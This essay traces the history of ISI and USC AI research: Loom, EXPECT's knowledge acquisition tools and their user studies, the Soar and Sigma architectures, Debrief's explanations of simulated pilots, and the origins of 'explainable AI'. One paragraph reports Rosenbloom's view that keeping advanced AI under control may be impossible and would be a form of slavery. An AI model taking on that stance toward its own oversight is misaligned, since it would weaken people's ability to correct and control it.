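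MacGregor reports that users sometimes complained about gaps in the classifier's reasoning but never about gaps in the query processor's. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the query processor's gaps did no harm, since a user who gets the answer "unknown" may not realize that Loom had enough information to answer.

More broadly, he argued that users needed the expressive power. No description logic of the time could express even "parents who have more sons than daughters", and CLASSIC left out constructs that users of NIKL and Loom considered essential. Many people evidently found an incomplete reasoner useful. He believed that Loom had more users than any other knowledge representation system, and according to the Information Sciences Institute's *Loom Project Home Page*, more than 80 universities and corporations received it.

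Reasoners for restricted languages could also be incomplete. Borgida and Patel-Schneider recall that the reasoner for a small language called KANDOR seemed complete until a researcher showed several years later that it was not. CLASSIC's own reasoner was incomplete under the standard meaning of its language, and they had to modify that meaning slightly to prove the reasoner complete.

MacGregor acknowledged several problems with Loom. He had wanted the classifier to find every inference that users expected, but extending the language opened new gaps as fast as his team closed old ones. Whenever Loom placed an individual under several concepts, it created a new concept for the combination. These added concepts filled up the hierarchy and slowed the system. Concepts also pointed directly at one another inside the program, so changing a definition required enormous bookkeeping. Because the inference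 strategies were built in, users could not add a rule to supply an inference that the classifier missed.

MacGregor still preferred Loom's method, which compares definitions part by part, to the main alternative, the tableau method. To test whether D subsumes C, a tableau reasoner tries to construct an individual that belongs to C but not to D. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, D subsumes C. MacGregor granted that this method finds subsumptions that Loom misses, but he forecast that it would be impractical for knowledge bases with as few as 100 to 1,000 individuals, when he was aiming for a million. He also objected that it fails when the knowledge base contains a contradiction, and that it cannot guarantee completeness for more expressive languages. Better algorithms and faster computers could overturn his forecast about size, but they cannot remove the limit on completeness, which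 follows from undecidability.

MacGregor's team eventually gave up on extending the description logic. Loom's successor, PowerLoom, represents knowledge in full first-order predicate logic, and its classifier uses technology from Loom's. The Information Sciences Institute's *PowerLoom Knowledge Representation & Reasoning System* lists version 5.0, from January 2023, as the latest.

### EXPECT: from explaining knowledge to acquiring it

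EES separated different kinds of knowledge so that a program could explain its advice. In *EXPECT*, Swartout and Gil applied the same separation to knowledge acquisition. Their main example is a program that evaluates military transport plans, estimating how many support personnel a plan needs and when the last of the material will arrive. Planners might use such a program in a crisis that nobody foresaw, and there may be no time to call in specialists to adapt it, so Swartout and Gil wanted the planners to be able to change it themselves.

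EXPECT stores facts, terminology and methods separately. Examples of facts are that Long Beach is the port for Los Angeles and that its berths are at most 50 feet deep. The terminology defines concepts such as "seaport", and the methods are procedures for achieving goals. Loom holds the facts and the terminology, and its classifier helps connect them to the methods.

Swartout and Gil wrote goals as verb clauses because people describe what they are doing that way. The goal of evaluating plan 3 has the verb "evaluate" and the object "plan 3". A method's capability description has the same form, for example "evaluate a deployment plan", where the terminology defines a deployment plan as one that includes movements of forces. EXPECT translates both clauses into Loom concepts. If plan 3 includes movements of forces, the classifier recognizes it as a deployment plan even if nobody has labeled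 it as one, so the capability description subsumes the goal and the method applies. If no method matches, EXPECT reformulates the goal, much as EES did.

As the program writer derives the evaluator, it adds a list of the facts each method uses to the design record. The method for the arrival date uses a plan's movements, and the method for personnel uses its force modules, the groups of forces assigned to the plan. When a planner enters a new deployment plan, EXPECT therefore requires the movements and the force modules. It treats the high-level strategic directives behind the plan as optional, because no method uses them. If somebody edits a method to use the directives, EXPECT starts to require them. The program writer explores every path the program could take, so the design record includes required facts that a trace of a single run would miss.

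New terminology can also reveal missing knowledge. Suppose the evaluator estimates support personnel by summing the numbers for airports and seaports, and a user defines a third kind, unloading personnel. EXPECT repeats the reformulation, gets three goals instead of two, and reports that no method achieves the third. It then offers an existing method as a first draft of the missing one.

### Repairing a gap

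Gil and Melz (1996), in *Explicit Representations of Problem-Solving Strategies to Support Knowledge Acquisition*, list the repairs that EXPECT suggests when no method achieves a goal:

- Change the method that contains the goal, by altering or deleting the goal.
- Change another method's capability description so that it matches the goal.
- Write a new method.
- Change a fact, concept or relation that the goal uses.

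They demonstrate these with a program that recommends rental trucks and trailers. A user adds a constraint that only customers with cars made after 1990 may rent trailers. EXPECT reports that it has no method for checking this constraint, and the user writes one that compares the car's year with 1990. From then on, EXPECT requests the year of each customer's car. If the knowledge base had stored the year as text, EXPECT would have reported that it had no method for comparing text with a number. The user could then have corrected the definition of "year", which is the last repair on the list.

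The new method in the example also has a small error. It accepts cars made in 1990, although the constraint was for cars made after 1990. EXPECT still treats the problem as solved because a method now exists and its parts fit together. Like the justifications of XPLAIN and EES, these checks do not detect knowledge that is consistent but wrong.

Gil and Melz compare EXPECT with SALT, a knowledge acquisition tool first used to configure elevators. SALT is built around one problem-solving strategy, propose-and-revise, in which a program extends a design step by step and applies a fix whenever the design violates a constraint. SALT therefore accepts three kinds of knowledge: constraints, fixes, and procedures for choosing values. The expert fills in a form for each kind. These forms provide strong guidance, and engineers can reuse the tool for other problems that suit the same strategy. But if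 an expert wants the program to resolve some violations before others, somebody has to reprogram SALT.

In EXPECT, the strategy is a set of methods that users can edit. When Gil and Melz added a step to select which violated constraint to fix first, EXPECT reported that it had no method for this step. After they wrote one, it requested the priorities that the method used. They concede that changing a strategy normally takes the skills of a knowledge engineer, a specialist in building such systems. An expert in the subject can still use EXPECT to add facts, such as the capacity of a new kind of truck, without changing the methods. SALT does not support adding such facts.

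### Did the guidance help?

ISI tested several tools built on EXPECT. *Designing Scripts to Guide Users in Modifying Knowledge-based Systems* (Tallis and Gil, 1999) describes one that guides users through common sequences of changes. Suppose a program calculates round-trip times for ships, and a user extends it to aircraft. The existing method covers only part of the new goal, so a script guides the user through copying the ship method and adapting the copy.

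In the first experiment, four people who already knew EXPECT each modified a knowledge base twice, once with the scripts and once without. The scripts reduced the time by 15% in the simpler scenario and 52% in the more complex one. In a second experiment, which used 37 scripts instead of seven, the time savings were also between 15% and 52%.

Tallis and Gil then tried the tool on five extensions that people outside the project had specified. The scripts guided 14 of the 16 necessary additions and changes to methods. They also revealed changes that the only participant had overlooked when making the same extensions without the tool months before. Because this participant had helped build the knowledge base, the test doesn't show how a newcomer would do.

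In *User Studies of an Interdependency-Based Interface for Acquiring Problem-Solving Knowledge*, Kim and Gil tested a wider range of people on EMeD, a tool that highlights missing methods and drafts them. The 12 participants were four EXPECT users, two people who knew similar AI systems, four with computer science training, and two project assistants with none. Each participant added 10 to 14 methods to a system that analyzed how an enemy might work around damage to a target. They did this once with EMeD and once, in a comparable scenario, with a version that had only the editor. Kim and Gil varied the order of the tools and scenarios.

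EMeD reduced the time by 32% on average, and by more for people with less experience. However, the experimenters measured this saving while giving hints to participants who got stuck. The project assistants often needed help to express a goal, and Kim and Gil expected that the assistants' times would otherwise have been very long. The assistants had also needed almost eight hours of training, compared with two for the EXPECT users.

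Kim and Gil (2000), in *Acquiring Problem-Solving Knowledge from End Users*, compared an improved version of EMeD with one that had its guidance removed. They gave four US Army officers about eight hours of training and asked them to extend a program that critiques military plans. Each officer had four tasks with the full EMeD and four comparable ones without the guidance. In each set, two tasks were simple changes to existing methods, and two harder ones required new methods. The officers completed almost twice as many tasks with the full EMeD, and none completed a harder task without the guidance. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but this result is better evidence that the guidance helped non-programmers than the 32% figure is.

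All these experiments compared EXPECT tools with versions that gave less guidance. *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* (1998) had called for comparisons between whole approaches to building expert systems, arguing that researchers could not yet demonstrate the benefits of reusable problem-solving methods. The ISI experiments do not provide such comparisons, because none tested EXPECT against a tool like SALT or against ordinary programming.

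The officers got used to EXPECT's formal language and coped with variables and if-then statements. They needed several examples before they could break a procedure into methods that called one another. They also struggled to follow chains of relations, such as from a military task to the units assigned to it and then to those units' level of command. Some had trouble starting a task when EMeD did not highlight where to begin, and partway through a longer change they were sometimes unsure whether they were on the right track.

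## Rosenbloom's cognitive architectures and agents that explain their decisions

Soar is a cognitive architecture that Paul Rosenbloom developed with John Laird and Allen Newell. It models the fixed structures of a mind, such as memory, decision making and learning, and also needs knowledge about a task to perform it. EXPECT could find a gap in its methods but needed a person to fill it, while Soar can fill some gaps itself by turning its own problem solving into new rules.

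Rosenbloom co-led Soar from 1983 to 1998, first at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and then at ISI, where he worked from 1987 to 2007. In 2008 he joined USC's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) and began a second architecture, Sigma. His memoir, *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025), presents both as attempts to get a wide range of intelligent behavior from a few simple mechanisms.

### How Soar solves problems and learns

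Soar represents a problem as a state, which is a set of facts about the situation, and operators, which are steps that change the state. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Suppose a simulated pilot has to fly around a storm:

1. Soar compares its rules with the state. Two rules match, and they propose the operators "turn left" and "turn right".
2. Other rules can supply preferences. If these favor one operator, Soar selects it, applies it and starts the cycle again.
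3. Here no rule favors either turn, so Soar reaches an impasse. It creates a subgoal of choosing between the turns.
4. In the subgoal, Soar tries each turn on a copy of the state. The left turn ends in a collision with a mountain, and the right turn ends in clear air. Soar concludes that right is better, which resolves the impasse.
5. A learning mechanism called chunking traces this conclusion back to the facts it depended on. It stores a new rule: if there is a storm ahead, a mountain to the left and clear air to the right, prefer the right turn.

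The next time these facts hold, the pilot turns right without an impasse. The new rule contains only the relevant facts and the conclusion, so it also applies in similar situations, such as at a different time of day. But it omits the imagined collision, which was the reason for avoiding the left turn. Soar still has the rules it used in the subgoal, but the new rule prevents the impasse that would make it use them again.

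Chunking came out of psychology. Rosenbloom and Newell had studied how people speed up with practice, and found that the time T for a task roughly follows a power law,

T = B × N^(−α)

where N is the number of times a person has done the task, and B and α are constants. If α is 0.5, the hundredth attempt takes a tenth as long as the first. They wanted a learning mechanism that would produce such curves, and compiling many steps into one rule does so.

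The drawback is that the reasons are lost. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor also lacked them, but because a programmer had left them out. Rosenbloom recalls that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, particularly liked how chunking could compile a shallow set of rules from experience with a deeper model. EES needed the deeper model for its explanations.

### What Soar got wrong, and Sigma's alternative

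Rosenbloom's own main complaint about Soar was that it could not simply memorize a fact, because chunking learned only from impasses. Soar had to create an artificial impasse, stop what it was doing and assemble the fact in a subgoal. In *Supraarchitectural Capability Integration*, Rosenbloom calls this process intrusive and says it never got beyond standalone demonstrations. By the late 1990s he felt he had reached a dead end. Laird carried on by giving Soar separate memories and learning mechanisms for facts and events, but Rosenbloom did not want to give up the simplicity of the original design.

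In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rosenbloom explains that early versions of Soar could not support all of cognition, and fell even further short on perception, movement and emotion. With Sigma, he tried to cover all of these using a small set of more general mechanisms.

Sigma stores knowledge as functions in a factor graph, a network that breaks one large function into smaller ones. Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations*, use an example with three variables:

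f(x, y, z) = y² + yz + 2xy + 2xz = (2x + y)(y + z)

The graph has a node for each variable and one for each factor. The first factor connects to x and y, and the second to y and z.

Suppose that each variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and that f gives the relative weight of each combination. One way to find the probability of each value of y is to calculate f for all 27 combinations. Sigma instead passes messages along the links. The first factor's message to y contains its totals over all values of x, and the second factor's message contains its totals over all values of z. Multiplying the two messages gives the weight of each value of y:

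| y | Total of 2x + y over x | Total of y + z over z | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 54 | 30% |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 108 | 60% |

The saving is small here but grows quickly. Ten such variables have 59,049 combinations, but if they form a chain in which each factor connects two neighbors, message passing needs only 81 factor values.

Sigma also uses messages to learn. They indicate how each stored function should change to fit experience better, and Sigma adjusts the functions slightly on every cycle, a method called gradient descent. Neural networks learn the same way, and Sigma can include them in its graph alongside rules, facts and probabilities. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Cognitive Architecture* page includes a demonstration set in a convenience store, with a simulated shoplifter and a security agent. Unlike Soar, Sigma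 cannot learn new rules from experience. Rosenbloom tried for years to add chunking but did not succeed.

Despite the change of mechanism, developers still write much of Sigma's knowledge as readable conditionals, such as one that adds every visible object to a list of objects the agent has seen. The learned numbers are harder to explain. They can show that one thing makes another more likely, but not why, just as XPLAIN could not justify the size of a dose reduction. Rosenbloom's four aims for Sigma were breadth, relevance to both human and artificial minds, simplicity and adequate speed, and did not include explanation.

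He did discuss controlling advanced AI with Muehlhauser, but stressed that he had no special expertise on the question. He was unsure whether AI could greatly exceed human general intelligence. He doubted that anyone could guarantee keeping AI in subjection if it matched or exceeded people, and he thought trying to do so would be a new form of slavery. He preferred to work out what rights and responsibilities different kinds of agents should have, even if AI eventually superseded humans. In the memoir, accepted for publication in January 2024, he writes that generative AI has "awe-inspiring generality" but also "dangerous incompleteness", and he expects it to revive interest in cognitive architectures.

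### Simulated pilots

In the 1990s, Rosenbloom's group at ISI and Laird's at the University of Michigan used Soar to control aircraft in military training simulations. Michigan worked mainly on airplanes, with a system called TacAir-Soar, and ISI worked mainly on helicopters and their commanders. A separate copy of Soar controlled each pilot, and the pilots communicated as a human unit would.

The biggest demonstration was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a training exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours. Jones, Laird and colleagues report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999) that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. Its automated pilots could coordinate with humans and accept new orders in flight. Rosenbloom recalls that key observers had the impression that a human was controlling each aircraft.

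However, an automated pilot can perform convincingly without acting for good reasons. It might misjudge the situation and still fire at the right moment, and an instructor who only watched the aircraft would not know.

### Debrief: replaying a decision to find what mattered

W. Lewis Johnson, also at ISI, built a program called Debrief that answers questions about a simulated pilot's decisions after a mission. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) explains that he did not follow the EES approach because deriving the whole program from explicit principles would have been difficult. Researchers were still working out how to represent tactical knowledge, and the pilot had to combine perception, planning and many other abilities in real time. Debrief instead works with an existing program. Developers specify which facts in the pilot's working memory are relevant to explanations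 and which operators count as decisions, but not how the pilot uses those facts.

In Johnson's example, a fighter on patrol detects an unknown aircraft, or "bogey". A radar aircraft confirms that the bogey is hostile, and the fighter shoots it down. Afterwards a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Recall.** During the mission, Debrief stored each decision with the facts that had changed since the previous one. It uses these records to reconstruct the situation.
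2. **Replay.** It runs the pilot's own rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that the pilot again chooses to use its weapons.
3. **Variation.** It removes facts one by one and tests the decision again. If the pilot now makes a different choice, the missing fact mattered.
4. **Report.** It lists the facts that mattered, and any action the pilot would have taken if the situation had been slightly different.

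In the first replay, chunking produces a new rule, which Johnson prints as "chunk-230". Under this rule, the pilot uses its weapons if the bogey is the primary threat and a known enemy, the pilot has contact with it and has chosen an interception path, and the situation satisfies the rules of engagement, which define when a fighter may attack. The rule omits the internal steps between these facts and the decision, which is an advantage here because such steps had cluttered the explanations that earlier programs translated from code.

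Debrief cannot print the rule's conditions, because Soar's designers deliberately made it impossible for a program in Soar to inspect its own rules, since people cannot inspect the workings of their memory either. Debrief can only observe whether a rule applies, so it removes facts and checks whether the rule still does. The new rule makes this much faster. If all its conditions are still satisfied after a fact is removed, the rule confirms the decision immediately and Debrief does not need another replay. In this example, Debrief needed only seven replays of altered situations.

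Debrief's answer includes the chosen interception path and the rules of engagement. It adds that under slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to reduce the distance. When the user asks why the pilot believed the situation satisfied the rules of engagement, Debrief replies that the bogey was a known enemy, the pilot had identified it electronically, and the radar aircraft had confirmed the identification.

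Debrief blurs the distinction between following a program's reasoning and reconstructing it. Johnson compared his approach to Wick and Thompson's because both construct explanations afterwards and leave out much of the original reasoning. But their system needed a separate knowledge base for explanations, whereas Debrief reruns the program that made the decision. This lets it report only facts that affect what the program does, which brings it close to the EES standard of fidelity.

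The method can miss some of the reasons for a decision. Chunking cannot always detect that a decision depended on the absence of something, as when a pilot attacks because no friendly aircraft is nearby. Johnson's remedy was for developers to record missing information explicitly, for instance with the value "unknown". Removing facts one at a time can also hide a reason if another would have led to the same decision. If either of two warnings would have made the pilot turn away, removing just one changes nothing, so both may seem irrelevant unless the program also tests removing both. Debrief identifies the facts behind a decision but does not justify it in Swartout's sense. It can report that the pilot needed confirmation from the radar aircraft, but not why good tactics require it.

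US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development, when it could describe or explain 66 types of event. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior and building confidence in it. The testers often wanted to question statements within an explanation, so he added the ability to explain beliefs. He gives no figures and no comparison with pilots who judged the behavior without explanations, so the tests were more useful for improving Debrief than for measuring its value.

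Researchers have since applied the same basic idea to neural networks. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that erase regions of an image one at a time to see which ones change a classifier's decision. These methods did not necessarily come from Debrief.

### From Debrief to "explainable artificial intelligence"

Debrief's influence on a later USC system is easier to document. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) name MYCIN, Debrief and EES as the work that motivated theirs. Van Lent worked at ICT, and his coauthors worked at the game company Quicksilver Software. The two organizations had jointly built *Full Spectrum Command*, a computer game for training US Army captains. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, and the AI breaks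 each order into smaller tasks. To clear a building, for example, one squad secures the perimeter before the others go in.

This made it hard for players to see how their orders had led to what the soldiers did, and they might blame the AI for their own mistakes. The game therefore logs tasks, changes to units and weapon fire. When players review a mission, they can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon: its mission, mission status, organization, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition. The idea of logging behavior and examining it afterwards came from Debrief, but van Lent and colleagues left out its replays under altered conditions.

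None of the five questions is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that the system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because the AI followed the steps by rote. They thought the most promising remedy was to have an automated planner derive the behavior from first principles, which was essentially XPLAIN's approach from more than twenty years earlier.

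The developers had also removed explanations of what smaller units were doing, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations had revealed behavior that did not follow Army doctrine. The explanations had thus exposed errors that were not apparent from watching the soldiers, as Swartout had hoped they would.

In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers who used the game rated its training value as high, and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, so they are not evidence that the explanations helped.

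Histories disagree about the origin of the term "explainable AI". *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) credits van Lent and colleagues with introducing it, while *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that people generally attribute it to a DARPA project. The term did not originate with DARPA, since their 2004 paper already used it and its abbreviation, XAI, but DARPA did much more to establish the field. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) dates explainable AI as a formal research enterprise to the agency's 2016 program. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program started in 2017 and lasted four years. Its goal was AI that could explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give users an idea of how it would behave in future. The shared name does not show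 that DARPA modeled the program on ICT's work.

### Did later researchers ignore the earlier work?

Mueller and colleagues wrote that a typical new system started from an untested assumption about what makes a good explanation and ended with an algorithm based on it. They said such work had "often ignored" more than 40 years of research on explanation, including Swartout's and Moore's. They found it remarkable that most systems gave everyone the same explanation without considering the user's goals and knowledge, which EES had tried to take into account in the 1980s. Clancey, one of the coauthors, knew the neglected research well from his early work on MYCIN, but that work also gave him a personal stake in the complaint.

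Recent accounts of the field partly support the complaint. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces explainability only to the early 1990s, when researchers began extracting rules from models whose workings were unclear. This leaves out MYCIN, XPLAIN and the first years of EES. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, in which interactive explanations, the kind EES had aimed to provide, contributed most to users' understanding. It concludes that most current systems do not give users the support they need to make sense of the AI.

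Other papers do mention the earlier research. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* mentions MYCIN's explanation component, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites both MYCIN and the 1991 paper on EES. A handful of papers is too few to show how common the neglect is, but "often ignored" seems fair as long as it does not mean "forgotten".

A more fundamental objection is that later researchers had good reason to move on. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that expert systems captured only the shallowest and most regular part of expertise, because experts cannot put their most valuable knowledge into if-then rules. On this view, language models succeeded by not requiring knowledge to be explicit. This is a strong argument against rebuilding modern AI as an expert system, and it also counts against design records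 and program writers, which need explicit knowledge. It is much weaker against the lessons Mueller and colleagues wanted researchers to learn, such as adapting an explanation to its user and testing whether it helps. Debrief's method of changing a situation and rerunning the decision also does not require anyone to write down what an expert knows.
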